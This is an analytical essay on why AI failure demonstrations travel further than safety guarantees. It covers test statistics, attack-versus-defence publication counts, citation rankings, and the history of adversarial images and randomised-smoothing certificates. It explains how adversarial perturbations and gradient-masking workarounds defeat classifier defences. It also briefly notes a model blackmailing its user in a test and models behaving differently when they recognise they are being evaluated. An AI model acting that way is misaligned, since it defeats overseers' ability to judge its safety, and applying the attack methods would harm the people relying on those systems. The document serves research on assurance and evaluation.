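# Why counterexamples travel further than guarantees in AI safety research

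## What a failure proves and what a guarantee must prove

Some findings in AI safety research are failures, such as a chatbot giving instructions for a weapon or a model blackmailing its user in a test. Others support safety, such as a proof that small changes to an image cannot alter a classifier's answer, or a trial in which a model gave novices no measurable help with a dangerous task. The failures appear to travel further, reaching newspapers, parliaments and funders as well as other researchers. If they do, that could skew what scientists work on and what the public fears. The extra attention could also be a fair response to the evidence, because a failure and a reassuring result do not prove the same amount.

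### One case against all cases

Suppose a company states that its chatbot never explains how to make nerve gas. One transcript in which the chatbot does so is a *counterexample*, and it refutes the statement. A *failure demonstration* is a published test or live presentation designed to show a counterexample. No number of harmless transcripts can prove the company right, because its statement covers every conversation that anyone could have with the chatbot. A *guarantee* is a proof or statistical bound that a system will not fail in a stated way under stated conditions. It claims less than the company's statement does, but it must still cover every case within those conditions.

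Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, finds the same asymmetry in how researchers judge each other's work: "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential." An *attack paper*, whose main contribution is a way to make a system fail, can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions. Reviewers expect a *defence paper*, which offers a way to prevent, detect or rule out failure, to hold up across many models and against attackers who adapt to it.

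Many counterexamples come from *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. The best known of these is the *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse.

A jailbreak doesn't show how often the failure happens in use. The same transcript could come from a model that fails once in 10,000 queries or one that fails once in a billion. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected failures as the number of queries times the failure rate. For a service that handles ten million queries a day, the higher rate would produce a thousand failures a day, and the lower rate about one every hundred days.

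The failure count also depends on how failure is defined. In that study's tests, Google's Gemma model failed to refuse in 14.14% of its answers but produced almost no gibberish, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6.10%. Both figures count as failures under a broad definition, but not under one limited to harmful answers. Testing each prompt only once also gives an unreliable rate, because models answer with some randomness. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 answers for each combination of prompt and settings and found failures that a single try would often have missed. Failures persisted, at about 5.5%, even with the randomness setting at zero.

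### The rule of three

A clean run of tests does support a claim about the failure rate, and the size of that claim follows from a short calculation. Suppose a tester sends a model $n$ prompts and sees no failure. Let $p$ be the true chance of failure on each prompt, and assume that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of a clean run is then $(1-p)^n$. The higher $p$ is, the less likely a clean run becomes. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of $p$ at which a clean run would come up only one time in twenty, and treat any higher value as ruled out with 95% confidence:

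$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05$, which is about $-3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the *rule of three*. Three hundred clean trials put the failure rate below about 1%. To put it below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials (29,956 without rounding). If one trial fails, the tester can still establish the same bound, but needs about 47,400 trials in total.

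*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites for AI models. AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest suite has 2,100.

| Prompts, all clean | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Chance that a model failing 1 time in 10,000 gets a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 95% |
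| 2,100 | 0.14% | 81% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 37% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

So the existing suites are long enough to provide useful evidence about failures that occur one time in 100, but far too short for failures that occur one time in 10,000.

Kaur also compared, in bits, how much evidence a clean run and a single failure provide about whether a model fails at a given rate or at half that rate. One bit doubles or halves the odds between the two hypotheses. With 520 prompts and a given rate of 1 in 1,000, a clean run provides 0.375 bits in favour of the lower rate, and one failure provides 0.625 bits in favour of the higher. At 1 in 100,000, the failure provides about 266 times as much evidence as the clean run. People are therefore right to pay more attention to the failure when the harm is rare. A reproduced failure also proves that the model can produce the output, while a clean run is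 almost no evidence that it can't.

Kaur finds that the order reverses for common harms. When the failure rate is 1%, a clean run carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a failure. But a model that fails 1% of the time should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the lower rate. By Kaur's formulas, a clean run outweighs a failure that is evidence for the higher rate only in a narrow range, between roughly 1.3 and 2.7 failures per thousand prompts.

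### The same argument at full scale

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the formula $C = 1 - R^n$, where $C$ is the confidence, $R$ is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, and $n$ is the number of failure-free miles. The rule of three is a rounded version of this formula at 95% confidence. To show with that confidence that self-driving cars do no worse than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

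That is the easier test, because it assumes a perfect record. To estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, long enough for 96 deaths to occur. To show that its cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, it would need 11 billion miles and about five centuries. Injuries are reported more often, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so the fleet could show that it matched that rate by driving 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months. Deaths are hard to measure because they are rare, and they become harder to measure as the cars improve. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would have to find other kinds of evidence.

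Ten years later, there is a fleet large enough to check this against. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company that grew out of Google's project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the mileage in the lenient calculation. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. It reports no comparison for deaths alone because it says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant one. Comparing rates of more common crashes takes far fewer miles. An outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, used about 50 million driverless miles and found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers. In Austin, where the sample was relatively small, the rate was 4% higher.

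### When the bound lapses

Shortly after the RAND figures appeared, Thomas (2016) added in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a message to a system safety mailing list, that the miles count only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers do. A chatbot test has the same weakness because the rule of three assumes that the test prompts come from the same source as the prompts the chatbot receives in use.

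An adversary breaks that assumption on purpose. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always makes a model fail. A tester who draws a few hundred prompts at random will probably miss it. An attacker who finds it can send it repeatedly and post it online, and the failure rate is 100% for everyone who copies it. More generally, Kaur points out that zero failures on one distribution of inputs puts no upper limit on the failure rate on another, unless something links the two. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows only that the benchmarks differ from ordinary traffic. They may be closer to what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

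The assumption of independence also fails easily. Benchmarks often include many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will tend to refuse the rest. With 25 variants per template and a mild correlation of 0.1 among them, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 150 independent prompts. A hundred probes from an expert who adjusts each one to the last answer count as a single trial.

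Developers also update their models, and a bound established for last month's version does not automatically carry over to the new one. Waymo's totals combine many software releases because splitting them up would leave too few miles for each. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a statistical certificate covers behaviour during the assessment and cannot guarantee behaviour if the system or its attacker later changes.

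A model can also behave differently in testing and in use even if it has not been updated. One possible reason is *evaluation awareness*, the model's recognition that it is probably being tested. If that recognition affects what the model does, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence about behaviour in use, and adding more prompts of the same kind does not help.

### Kinds of assurance result

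A guarantee is one kind of *assurance result*, which is any finding that supports safety. It matters which kind of result someone has, because different things overturn each kind.

A mathematical proof is the hardest kind of guarantee to overturn because, if it is correct, no counterexample exists within its conditions. A common form in work on image classifiers is the *certificate*, a guarantee that the classifier's answer stays the same for every input within a stated distance of a given one. A critic can look for an error in the proof or in the software that implements it, or can accept the proof and argue that its conditions leave out what real attackers do, such as changing an image by more than the stated distance. The theorem would still be true in that case, but it might be less useful in practice.

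A statistical bound can hold despite an occasional failure, as the 47,400 trials above show. It is no longer valid if failures occur more often than it allows, or if someone shows that the trials were not independent or the inputs not representative.

A *null result* comes from a study that looked for a danger or an effect and did not find one it could distinguish from chance. A larger or more sensitive study can reverse it, so readers need to know how likely the study was to find the danger if it existed. Kaur proposes testing this by running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability. If a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, one unsuccessful campaign provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If it breaks 90% of safe models as well, an unsuccessful campaign provides no evidence.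 Developers rarely publish what a reader would need to make this judgement. In nine public disclosures about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm-rate measurement that included exact counts of both failures and trials.

Detectors, which flag bad behaviour or a bad model, can miss bad cases or flag good ones. A single miss refutes the claim that a detector catches everything, and attackers have good reason to build a case it will miss. False alarms are a less obvious problem. If a detector catches 99% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one output in 10,000 is bad, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The people who check the alarms may then stop checking.

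The last kind is the fix, a change that makes a failure rarer. Its supporters have to show that the failure rate fell after the change, which takes more data than establishing a simple bound. Kaur estimates that an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5% requires about 3,700 prompts for each version. A fix fails if the failure returns under new inputs or in a later version of the model, or if the change only hid the failure from the test.

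### Measuring reach

*Reach* is how far a result travels. It is separate from merit, since a mistaken result can travel far. No single number measures reach, so the practical measures here are citations, press coverage, mentions by lawmakers and officials, and the money that follows a result.

Citations are the easiest thing to count, but they take time to accumulate, and a researcher may cite a defence only to report having broken it. Zhang, who counted papers through the reference lists of surveys, warns that these lists underrepresent recent work because surveys take time to write and review. Zhang also describes a bias that matters more when comparing failures with assurance, which is that companies often keep their defences private while outsiders publish the attacks. A defence that works well in a product may therefore have no paper to cite.

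Press coverage appears within days and shows what the public had a chance to see. But a count of articles can include the same story many times, because fifty outlets can carry one agency report. A company's publicity office can also draw attention to a modest finding, and the version that spreads may exaggerate what the researchers found.

A mention in a hearing or an official document brings a result closer to a decision. Transcripts make these mentions searchable, but a lawmaker may cite a striking example just to support a position they had already taken. Officials can also rely on a technical result when they draft a rule and never mention it.

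Funding is the most telling form of attention because it costs the most, but it is also the hardest to trace. Funders rarely record which finding prompted a grant or budget line, and the money can arrive years later. The amount also depends on what the work costs. Developing proofs for large systems may require years of salaries, while someone with an ordinary account can find a jailbreak in an afternoon. A large grant for guarantees therefore does not necessarily mean that funders found them more persuasive than counterexamples.

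## How many attack and defence papers are written and cited

In May 2026, Zhang published a count of attack and defence papers in AI security, the field that studies how an adversary could fool, rob or misuse a machine-learning system. The papers came from the reference lists of 16 "systematisation of knowledge" papers, which are long overviews that security researchers write once a topic has a large literature. Zhang excluded surveys, datasets, benchmarks and papers with no clear leaning, and labelled the rest as attack or defence papers by their main contribution. After removing duplicates, Zhang was left with 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, or 1.24 attack papers for every defence paper.

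Attack papers have a modest lead over defence papers, and its size depends heavily on which overviews are included. Suya and colleagues' overview of black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but not inspect it, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Li and colleagues' overview of certified robustness, the literature on certificates, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. Before Zhang removed duplicates, the 16 overviews together listed 787 attack papers and 563 defence papers, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio would be 1.10 without Suya's overview and 1.92 without Li's.

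The typical overview is a more reliable guide than the total across all overviews. By the counts in Zhang's appendix, 12 of the 16 overviews cite more attack papers than defence papers (the main text gives 11), and the median overview cites about 1.8 attack papers per defence paper.

Zhang also counted papers in 21 ordinary surveys and reports a mean ratio of 2.15 attacks per defence, based on the 15 surveys with usable figures for both. This mean overstates the imbalance. If one survey cites 40 attacks and 10 defences and another cites the reverse, the totals are equal, but the ratios are 4 and 0.25, which average 2.125. Zhang's mean also omits a survey of machine unlearning (methods for making a model forget some of its training data) that has 14 attacks and 68 defences in the appendix. Including it would lower the mean to about 2.03. The median is 1.8 with or without it, the same as for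 the systematisation papers.

The best single figure for the ratio of attacks to defences is probably 1.8 to 1, though it partly reflects what people choose to survey. The most attack-heavy overviews each cover a class of attack, and the most defence-heavy ones cover a defensive method. If more researchers wrote overviews of defences, the ratio would fall even if nobody wrote a new defence.

### Where the papers appear

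The ratio of attack to defence papers varies widely between conferences. In Zhang's sample, security venues published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, or 2.10 to 1, while AI venues published 332 and 297, or 1.12 to 1. All four leading security conferences published more attack papers than defence papers, with ratios from 1.95 to 1 at ACM CCS to 3.50 to 1 at USENIX Security. The main machine-learning conferences published more defence papers, with 0.95 attack papers per defence paper at ICLR, 0.84 at ICML and 0.82 at NeurIPS.

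Zhang takes this as a sign that publishing norms shape the imbalance, since the subject is the same at both kinds of venue. That seems plausible, but authors also choose where to send their work, and would naturally send a new training method with a proof to ICML and a working exploit to USENIX Security. We can't tell from the counts how much of the imbalance comes from what reviewers accept and how much from what authors submit.

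Computer vision doesn't fit a simple split between security and AI either. CVPR, the largest vision conference in the sample, published 4.64 attacks per defence, and the ratios at ICCV and ECCV were 10 and 17. Ratios that high probably rest on a handful of defence papers, so the exact values mean little. But all three conferences clearly published more attacks than defences, which Zhang attributes to the long influence of adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier err. In that literature, attacks became the standard way to measure a model's weaknesses, while it was hard for defences to stay credible.

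### Why there might be more attacks

We have already discussed two of Zhang's explanations: reviewers hold defences to a harsher standard, and companies keep their own defences private. The others concern what counts as new, what makes a good paper, which work lasts and what resources it takes.

Researchers can get a new result by applying a known attack technique to a new model or interface. Meeus and colleagues, in one of the 16 overviews, describe a surge of papers on membership inference (working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data) after the release of the GPT models. They also found that many of these papers had weak or flawed evaluations, which suggests that attack papers could be published despite low quality as well as narrow scope.

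An attack paper also has a ready-made story, in which people trust a system, an assumption fails and the authors expose the weakness. A defence paper typically reports that a method withstood every attack the authors tried, and someone may break the defence a month after publication. Even a defence that works can create other problems for a careful reviewer to ask about. Duddu and colleagues found that a method that makes a model more robust can weaken its privacy.

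Zhang suspects that attacks keep their prestige longer too. Long after an exploit has stopped working, researchers may still remember the vulnerability as a discovery about how models behave, whereas they see a defence as a temporary repair. Attacks can also take fewer resources than defences. An academic laboratory can copy a neural network by measuring physical signals from the chip that runs it, using fairly accessible equipment, but stopping the leak may require new hardware.

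Zhang doesn't test these explanations against one another, and some would be hard to test from reference lists. Their remedies differ, though, since conferences could change how they review defences but can't make hardware cheap to redesign.

### Is the imbalance a problem?

One of two objections Zhang considers is that an attack-heavy literature may be what the field needs, because nobody can defend a system before knowing how it fails. Attack research can also reassure people by showing that a threat is weaker than they thought. Du and colleagues reviewed gradient leakage attacks, which reconstruct private data from the updates a model sends during training, and found some of the threats weaker than earlier papers had suggested.

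Zhang replies that if exploration explained the imbalance, the gap should have narrowed as the field matured. Instead it opened around 2016 and was widest in 2021. It narrows after 2022, which Zhang attributes to the lag in surveys. But a gap in the number of papers widens as a field grows, even if the ratio stays the same. For example, 12 attacks and 10 defences differ by 2, while 120 and 100 differ by 20. New kinds of system also kept appearing, so parts of the field may have returned to an early stage several times. Zhang's reply works better for older topics such as adversarial images, where another attack probably adds less than a good defence would.

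The other objection is that the main problem is too little use of existing defences. Many of them slow a system down, reduce its accuracy or need changes to infrastructure, and more papers wouldn't fix that. Zhang largely accepts this and widens the proposal to include engineering and maintenance, but adds that other researchers can't build on a defence known only inside one company.

The bigger limitation for measuring reach is that Zhang counted how many papers the overviews mention, not how often each one is cited. Researchers could publish equal numbers of attacks and defences and still give nearly all their attention to the attacks. Zhang also acknowledges that the figures may not capture safety, alignment or governance research.

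### The most-cited papers

*Security Papers from the 2020s*, a ranking kept at TU Berlin, lists the ten most-cited papers of each year from the top security conferences. Its Google Scholar counts date from November 2024 to January 2025, when the 2024 papers were still new. For each year, the table shows the highest-ranked paper about attacks on AI systems and the highest-ranked one about protecting against AI failures or misuse. Papers are classified by title, and privacy protection counts as defence.

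| Year | Leading attack paper | Citations | Leading defence paper | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Corrupting a model that many devices train together | 1,296 | Querying a neural network privately | 528 |
| 2021 | Extracting training data from language models | 1,721 | Machine unlearning | 866 |
| 2022 | Membership inference | 668 | Countering hidden triggers in jointly trained models | 302 |
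| 2023 | Extracting training data from image generators | 578 | Overview of certified robustness | 202 |
| 2024 | Jailbreak prompts collected from the internet | 372 | Detecting AI-generated images | 147 |

The attack paper ranks first in all five years and has two to three times as many citations as the leading defence paper. In 2024, jailbreak papers also ranked second, sixth and seventh.

Guarantees do appear on the list, however. For 2023, the overview of certified robustness ranks third. A paper presenting a new backdoor attack ranks sixth, and one on provable robustness against backdoor attacks ranks seventh. A backdoor is a hidden trigger, planted during training, that makes a model misbehave. Both papers have 177 citations, while the average 2023 paper in the ranking's data had about 12. This is only one pair of papers, and people often cite overviews for convenience, but the rankings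 are still hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers ignore guarantees as such.

The ranking also leaves out NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the conferences most favourable to defences. It covers only security venues, where Zhang found two attack papers for every defence paper. A list of the ten most-cited papers also doesn't show how often a typical paper is cited, which matters because of how citations are spread across attack papers.

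### Why standard attacks collect citations

Attack papers would have some of their lead in a citation ranking even if no researcher preferred them. A defence paper claims that a method stops attacks, so it has to test the method against the strongest known attacks, and a reviewer will ask for any that are missing. Over time a few attacks become the standard test, and every new defence paper cites them.

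A hypothetical field has 40 attack papers and 40 defence papers, all equally good, and four of the attacks have become standard. The next year, 20 new defence papers each test their method against the four standard attacks and compare it with four earlier defences. That makes 80 citations for attacks and 80 for defences. The four standard attacks get 20 citations each, while the 40 earlier defences get 2 each if the comparisons are spread evenly.

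The four most cited papers in this field are all attacks, and each has ten times as many citations as any defence. Attack papers still average 2 citations, the same as defence papers, because the other 36 attacks have none. The mechanism makes only a few attacks well known.

Some defences also become standard points of comparison. But beating a defence is no longer impressive once someone has broken it, while an old attack remains useful as a minimum test. New attack papers also cite the standard attacks when they compare their methods with them.

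Zhang's lists offer a rough check on this. They contain 787 attack entries but only 644 different attack papers, so 18% of the entries are repeats. Only 8% of the defence entries are repeats (563 entries and 518 papers). The same attacks therefore recur across overviews on different subjects more than the same defences do, as the mechanism predicts. Some of the overlap arises because two of the overviews cover nearly the same topic, gradient leakage. But even if every paper on the shorter of those two lists also appeared on the longer one, attacks would still repeat more than twice as often as defences among the remaining entries.

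A high citation count doesn't necessarily show that an attack paper persuaded anyone, because researchers also cite a standard attack when they only run it as a test. A comparison of influence should count citations from people who changed their view or their work because of a paper, but none of the counts here separate those out.

### Other reasons a paper gets cited

Attack papers may also be cited more for reasons unrelated to being attacks. *Four decades of security and privacy research* (Demir, Böttger and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 13,000 papers from 11 security venues, published up to 2023. Papers were cited more when they appeared at the highest-ranked conferences, had more co-authors, or dealt with popular or emerging topics. Jailbreaking was a very popular topic in 2024, so a fair comparison would match a jailbreak attack paper from that year with a jailbreak defence paper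 from the same year and conference, written by a team of similar size.

Company papers also tend to be cited more than university papers. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The study divided credit for each paper among the authors' institutions. Company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22, with OpenAI at 278 and Anthropic at 131. After adjustment for topic, a company paper's odds of being among the 1% most cited were still about 4.5 times those of a university paper.

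Strauss and colleagues don't separate attacks from defences, but their results count against a simple rule that papers showing failures get cited more. Among companies' safety papers, the citations went mainly to work on alignment (training models to behave as intended) and on testing and evaluation. Their data also missed OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions, which they put at 13,000 citations, more than seven times the count of the most-cited attack in the TU Berlin ranking. That paper describes a way to improve models' behaviour, so it is closer to a fix than to a counterexample. But the method also made the models much more useful, which most certificates don't do, so even developers who didn't care about safety had good reason to adopt it.

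### What safety researchers publish

Security is only part of AI safety. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), an earlier review of the wider field, covered 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers that were in databases by November 2023. It sorted them into eight types of risk, of which adversarial attacks were the third least common. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which are ordinary problems that involve no attacker. The database search required words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which probably favoured work described as protective. Even so, much of the research published as safety work by then was about neither attacks nor defences against them.

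A much larger count covers later years. *Whose Safety?*, by Silva and Serena Oduro (2026), uses language models to sort the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted at ten AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Its purpose was to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people, and none of the safety papers named Black communities. The results also show that safety papers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of that year's papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%.

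In 2020, 56% of the safety papers were about understanding how models work, but by 2025 only 33% were. Over the same period, the combined share of papers on robustness, defence, control of capabilities, and threat modelling and evaluation rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal decision-maker would behave, fell from 18% to under 1%.

The shares for 2020 are based on only 34 papers, so the start of the trend is uncertain. Agent foundations went from 6 papers to about 8, so theory didn't shrink, but everything else grew. Work on understanding models, for example, went from 19 papers to more than 400.

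Silva describes the change as a move towards attacking and constraining language models. The broad categories mix these two activities, which need to be separated to compare failures with assurance. The finer subjects allow a rough separation. Over the six years there were 422 papers on red-teaming, 127 on adversarial robustness and 124 on safeguards. Red-teaming papers therefore outnumber protective ones by 1.7 to 1, close to the median in Zhang's overviews. But there were also 398 papers on alignment training, the field's main method of making models safer. If training a model to refuse harmful requests counts as defence, protective papers outnumber red-teaming papers by 1.5 to 1.

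In a separate coding of methods, 21% of the safety papers design an attack. Some of them may do so to test a defence of their own.

Two features of the data limit what they can show about the best-known results. Silva classed the robustness of image classifiers as reliability, so the safety count excludes most of the certificate literature. The sample also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrusted models. If a company describes a model's blackmail attempt in its own report, that report isn't in the conference data, even if many newspapers cover it.

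### Who checks the results

An assurance result becomes more convincing when someone with no stake in it tries to break it and fails. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) looked for such checks in a pilot sample of ten alignment papers. Four were about training models from human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety evaluation, two about the inner workings of models and one about robustness. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim.

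The reasoning behind the rule of three applies to Navaie's result of zero out of ten, because the sample is small. The 95% interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so as many as a quarter of alignment papers could report independent checks and a sample like this could still contain none. Navaie was also the only coder. A fuller study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, was in progress when the pilot appeared. The pilot supports little beyond the claim that such checks aren't routine. The measure also misses replications done after a paper appears, since the paper can't cite them.

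The same ten papers did better at disclosing limitations, with nine discussing limitations or remaining risk in substance. Only four reported worst-case or adversarial results. These were the four papers on red-teaming and robustness, which are about such tests. None of the papers on human feedback or the inner workings of models reported any.

In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on several research practices. Three of the four groups of papers averaged between 0.75 and 1 for independent verification, which also gave credit for materials that would let others repeat the work. Navaie calls these scores "near zero", which is too harsh. The fourth group, red-teaming and safety evaluation, did score zero. It contained only two papers, too few to tell us much about the field, but they show that research on failures can go unchecked too.

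Checking an attack usually takes less work than checking a defence. If a jailbreak paper prints its prompt and the model is still available, a sceptical reader can try it within minutes. To check a defence, the reader has to rebuild it, devise attacks suited to it and decide when enough of them have failed. If one succeeds, the reader has a new attack paper, but if they all fail, the null result will be harder to publish.

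## Adversarial images and robustness certificates, 2013–2026

Image classifiers have the longest record of a counterexample and a guarantee on the same question. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a neural network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a different label. They found such a change for every picture they tried, on every network they studied, and the altered pictures were hard to tell from the originals. In one set, AlexNet, the best-known image classifier of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

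Szegedy and colleagues named these pictures *adversarial examples*. Random changes are far less effective. In tests on handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left a classifier with 51% accuracy, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced it to zero. Some of the altered digits also fooled networks they weren't designed for, with success rates from 2% to 87% depending on the pair of networks, so an attacker can sometimes prepare an image on one network and use it against another.

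### The panda

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the picture that became the field's emblem. It shows a photograph of a panda, a faint pattern of coloured noise, and the sum of the two. The sum looks like the same panda, but the classifier labels it a gibbon. Researchers still use a panda to introduce the subject, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) does.

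"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also offered an explanation for why such small changes can fool a classifier. A simple classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by a small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that favours the wrong answer, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of values and $m$ is the average size of the weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the $\epsilon$ of 0.007 used for the panda would move the total by about 1,050 times the average weight. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about three times the average weight.

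Deep networks are more complicated than this, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. Their attack takes a single step:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the error that training is meant to reduce, for a network with weights $\theta$, an image $x$ and its correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction to change each pixel value to increase that error, and $\eta$ is the pattern the attacker adds to the image.

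The panda paper also included a defence called *adversarial training*. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples alongside ordinary ones, and its error rate against their attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the attack still worked, the classifier's average confidence in its wrong answers was 81.4%. Despite the improvement, there was no proof that a better attack would fail.

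### Nine defences at one conference

Many more defences followed, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls 2018 "a loud year" for them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR that year against an attacker who knows everything about the model except the outcome of its random choices. They broke six completely and one partly, while staying within the limits on attacks that each paper had set.

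All seven defences had the same weakness. They made the gradient useless to the standard attacks, which follow it to find a damaging change, but they did not remove the adversarial examples. For example, some added a step that has no gradient, and others altered the image at random. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step with a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient, and averaged over the random choices. One defence randomly resized and padded each image, and its designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Averaging over those choices reduced its accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

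The two defences that held up were adversarial training and a close relative. Athalye and colleagues could not push accuracy below what either paper claimed, although the stronger defence kept only 47% accuracy under attack. Another defence combined adversarial training with a new way of encoding pixels and reported 80%. Athalye and colleagues' attack cut that to 30%, so adding the encoding had made adversarial training worse.

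"Seven of nine" needs two qualifications. One of the seven was a method for detecting adversarial examples and was not intended as a defence. More importantly, Athalye and colleagues left out two ICLR papers that offered proofs, along with one that claimed protection only against attackers who can't see inside the model. The result therefore applies only to defences supported by experiments. It gives no reason to distrust those supported by proofs and, if anything, makes them more appealing.

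### A proof made from noise

Researchers could already prove, for small networks, that no small change to an image would alter the network's answer. But checking every possible change exactly is NP-complete for common networks (reviewed in Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026, *Lipschitz Thinking*), and known methods soon become too slow as networks grow. With *randomised smoothing*, researchers avoid this problem by building a different classifier from the network and proving guarantees about that classifier. Others had proposed the method and proved weaker guarantees before Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the largest guarantee that the method's measurements can support.

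Take an ordinary classifier $f$ and an image $x$. Add a small random number to every pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and ask $f$ for a label. Do this many times. The smoothed classifier $g$ gives whichever label $f$ is most likely to give:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \, P(f(x+\varepsilon) = c), \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Now suppose that $f$ gives the winning label with probability at least $p$, and an attacker moves the image a distance $d$. The noisy copies of the old image and the new one come from overlapping clouds, which limits how many votes can change. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes. It is one that divides the space of images with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. Even for that classifier, the winning label keeps a share of

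$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it. The label keeps its majority as long as this share is above one half, which is true for every $d$ smaller than

$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is about 2.33 and $R$ is about 1.16. If the attacker moves the image by a distance of 1, the winning label's share could fall from 99% to 63%, but it still wins. (This version of the formula lumps all the other labels together as one rival. The full theorem bounds the runner-up separately and can give a larger radius.)

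The proof assumes nothing about $f$, so it works for a network of any size. That was the method's big advantage over earlier certificates.

In practice nobody knows $p$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on $p$, with a 0.1% chance of error. In the example, showing that $p$ is at least 0.99 would require $f$ to assign the winning label to about 99.1% of those 100,000 copies. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure gives no certificate.

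This reasoning is close to the rule of three and has the same limit. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, they show only that $p$ is above about 0.99993, which caps the radius at 1.9 when $\sigma$ is 0.5. But the certificate has an advantage over a chatbot test because the tester generates the noise, which makes the trials independent and drawn from the right distribution by design, apart from rounding errors.

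### What the certificate covers

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. No other certified defence had worked at that scale. For each radius, the table gives the best result across the noise levels tested.

| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
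| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about four points. Protection also reduces accuracy. An undefended network that Athalye and colleagues used classified 78% of ImageNet photographs correctly. Certification is also slow, taking 110 seconds for one image, compared with 0.15 seconds for a prediction without a certificate.

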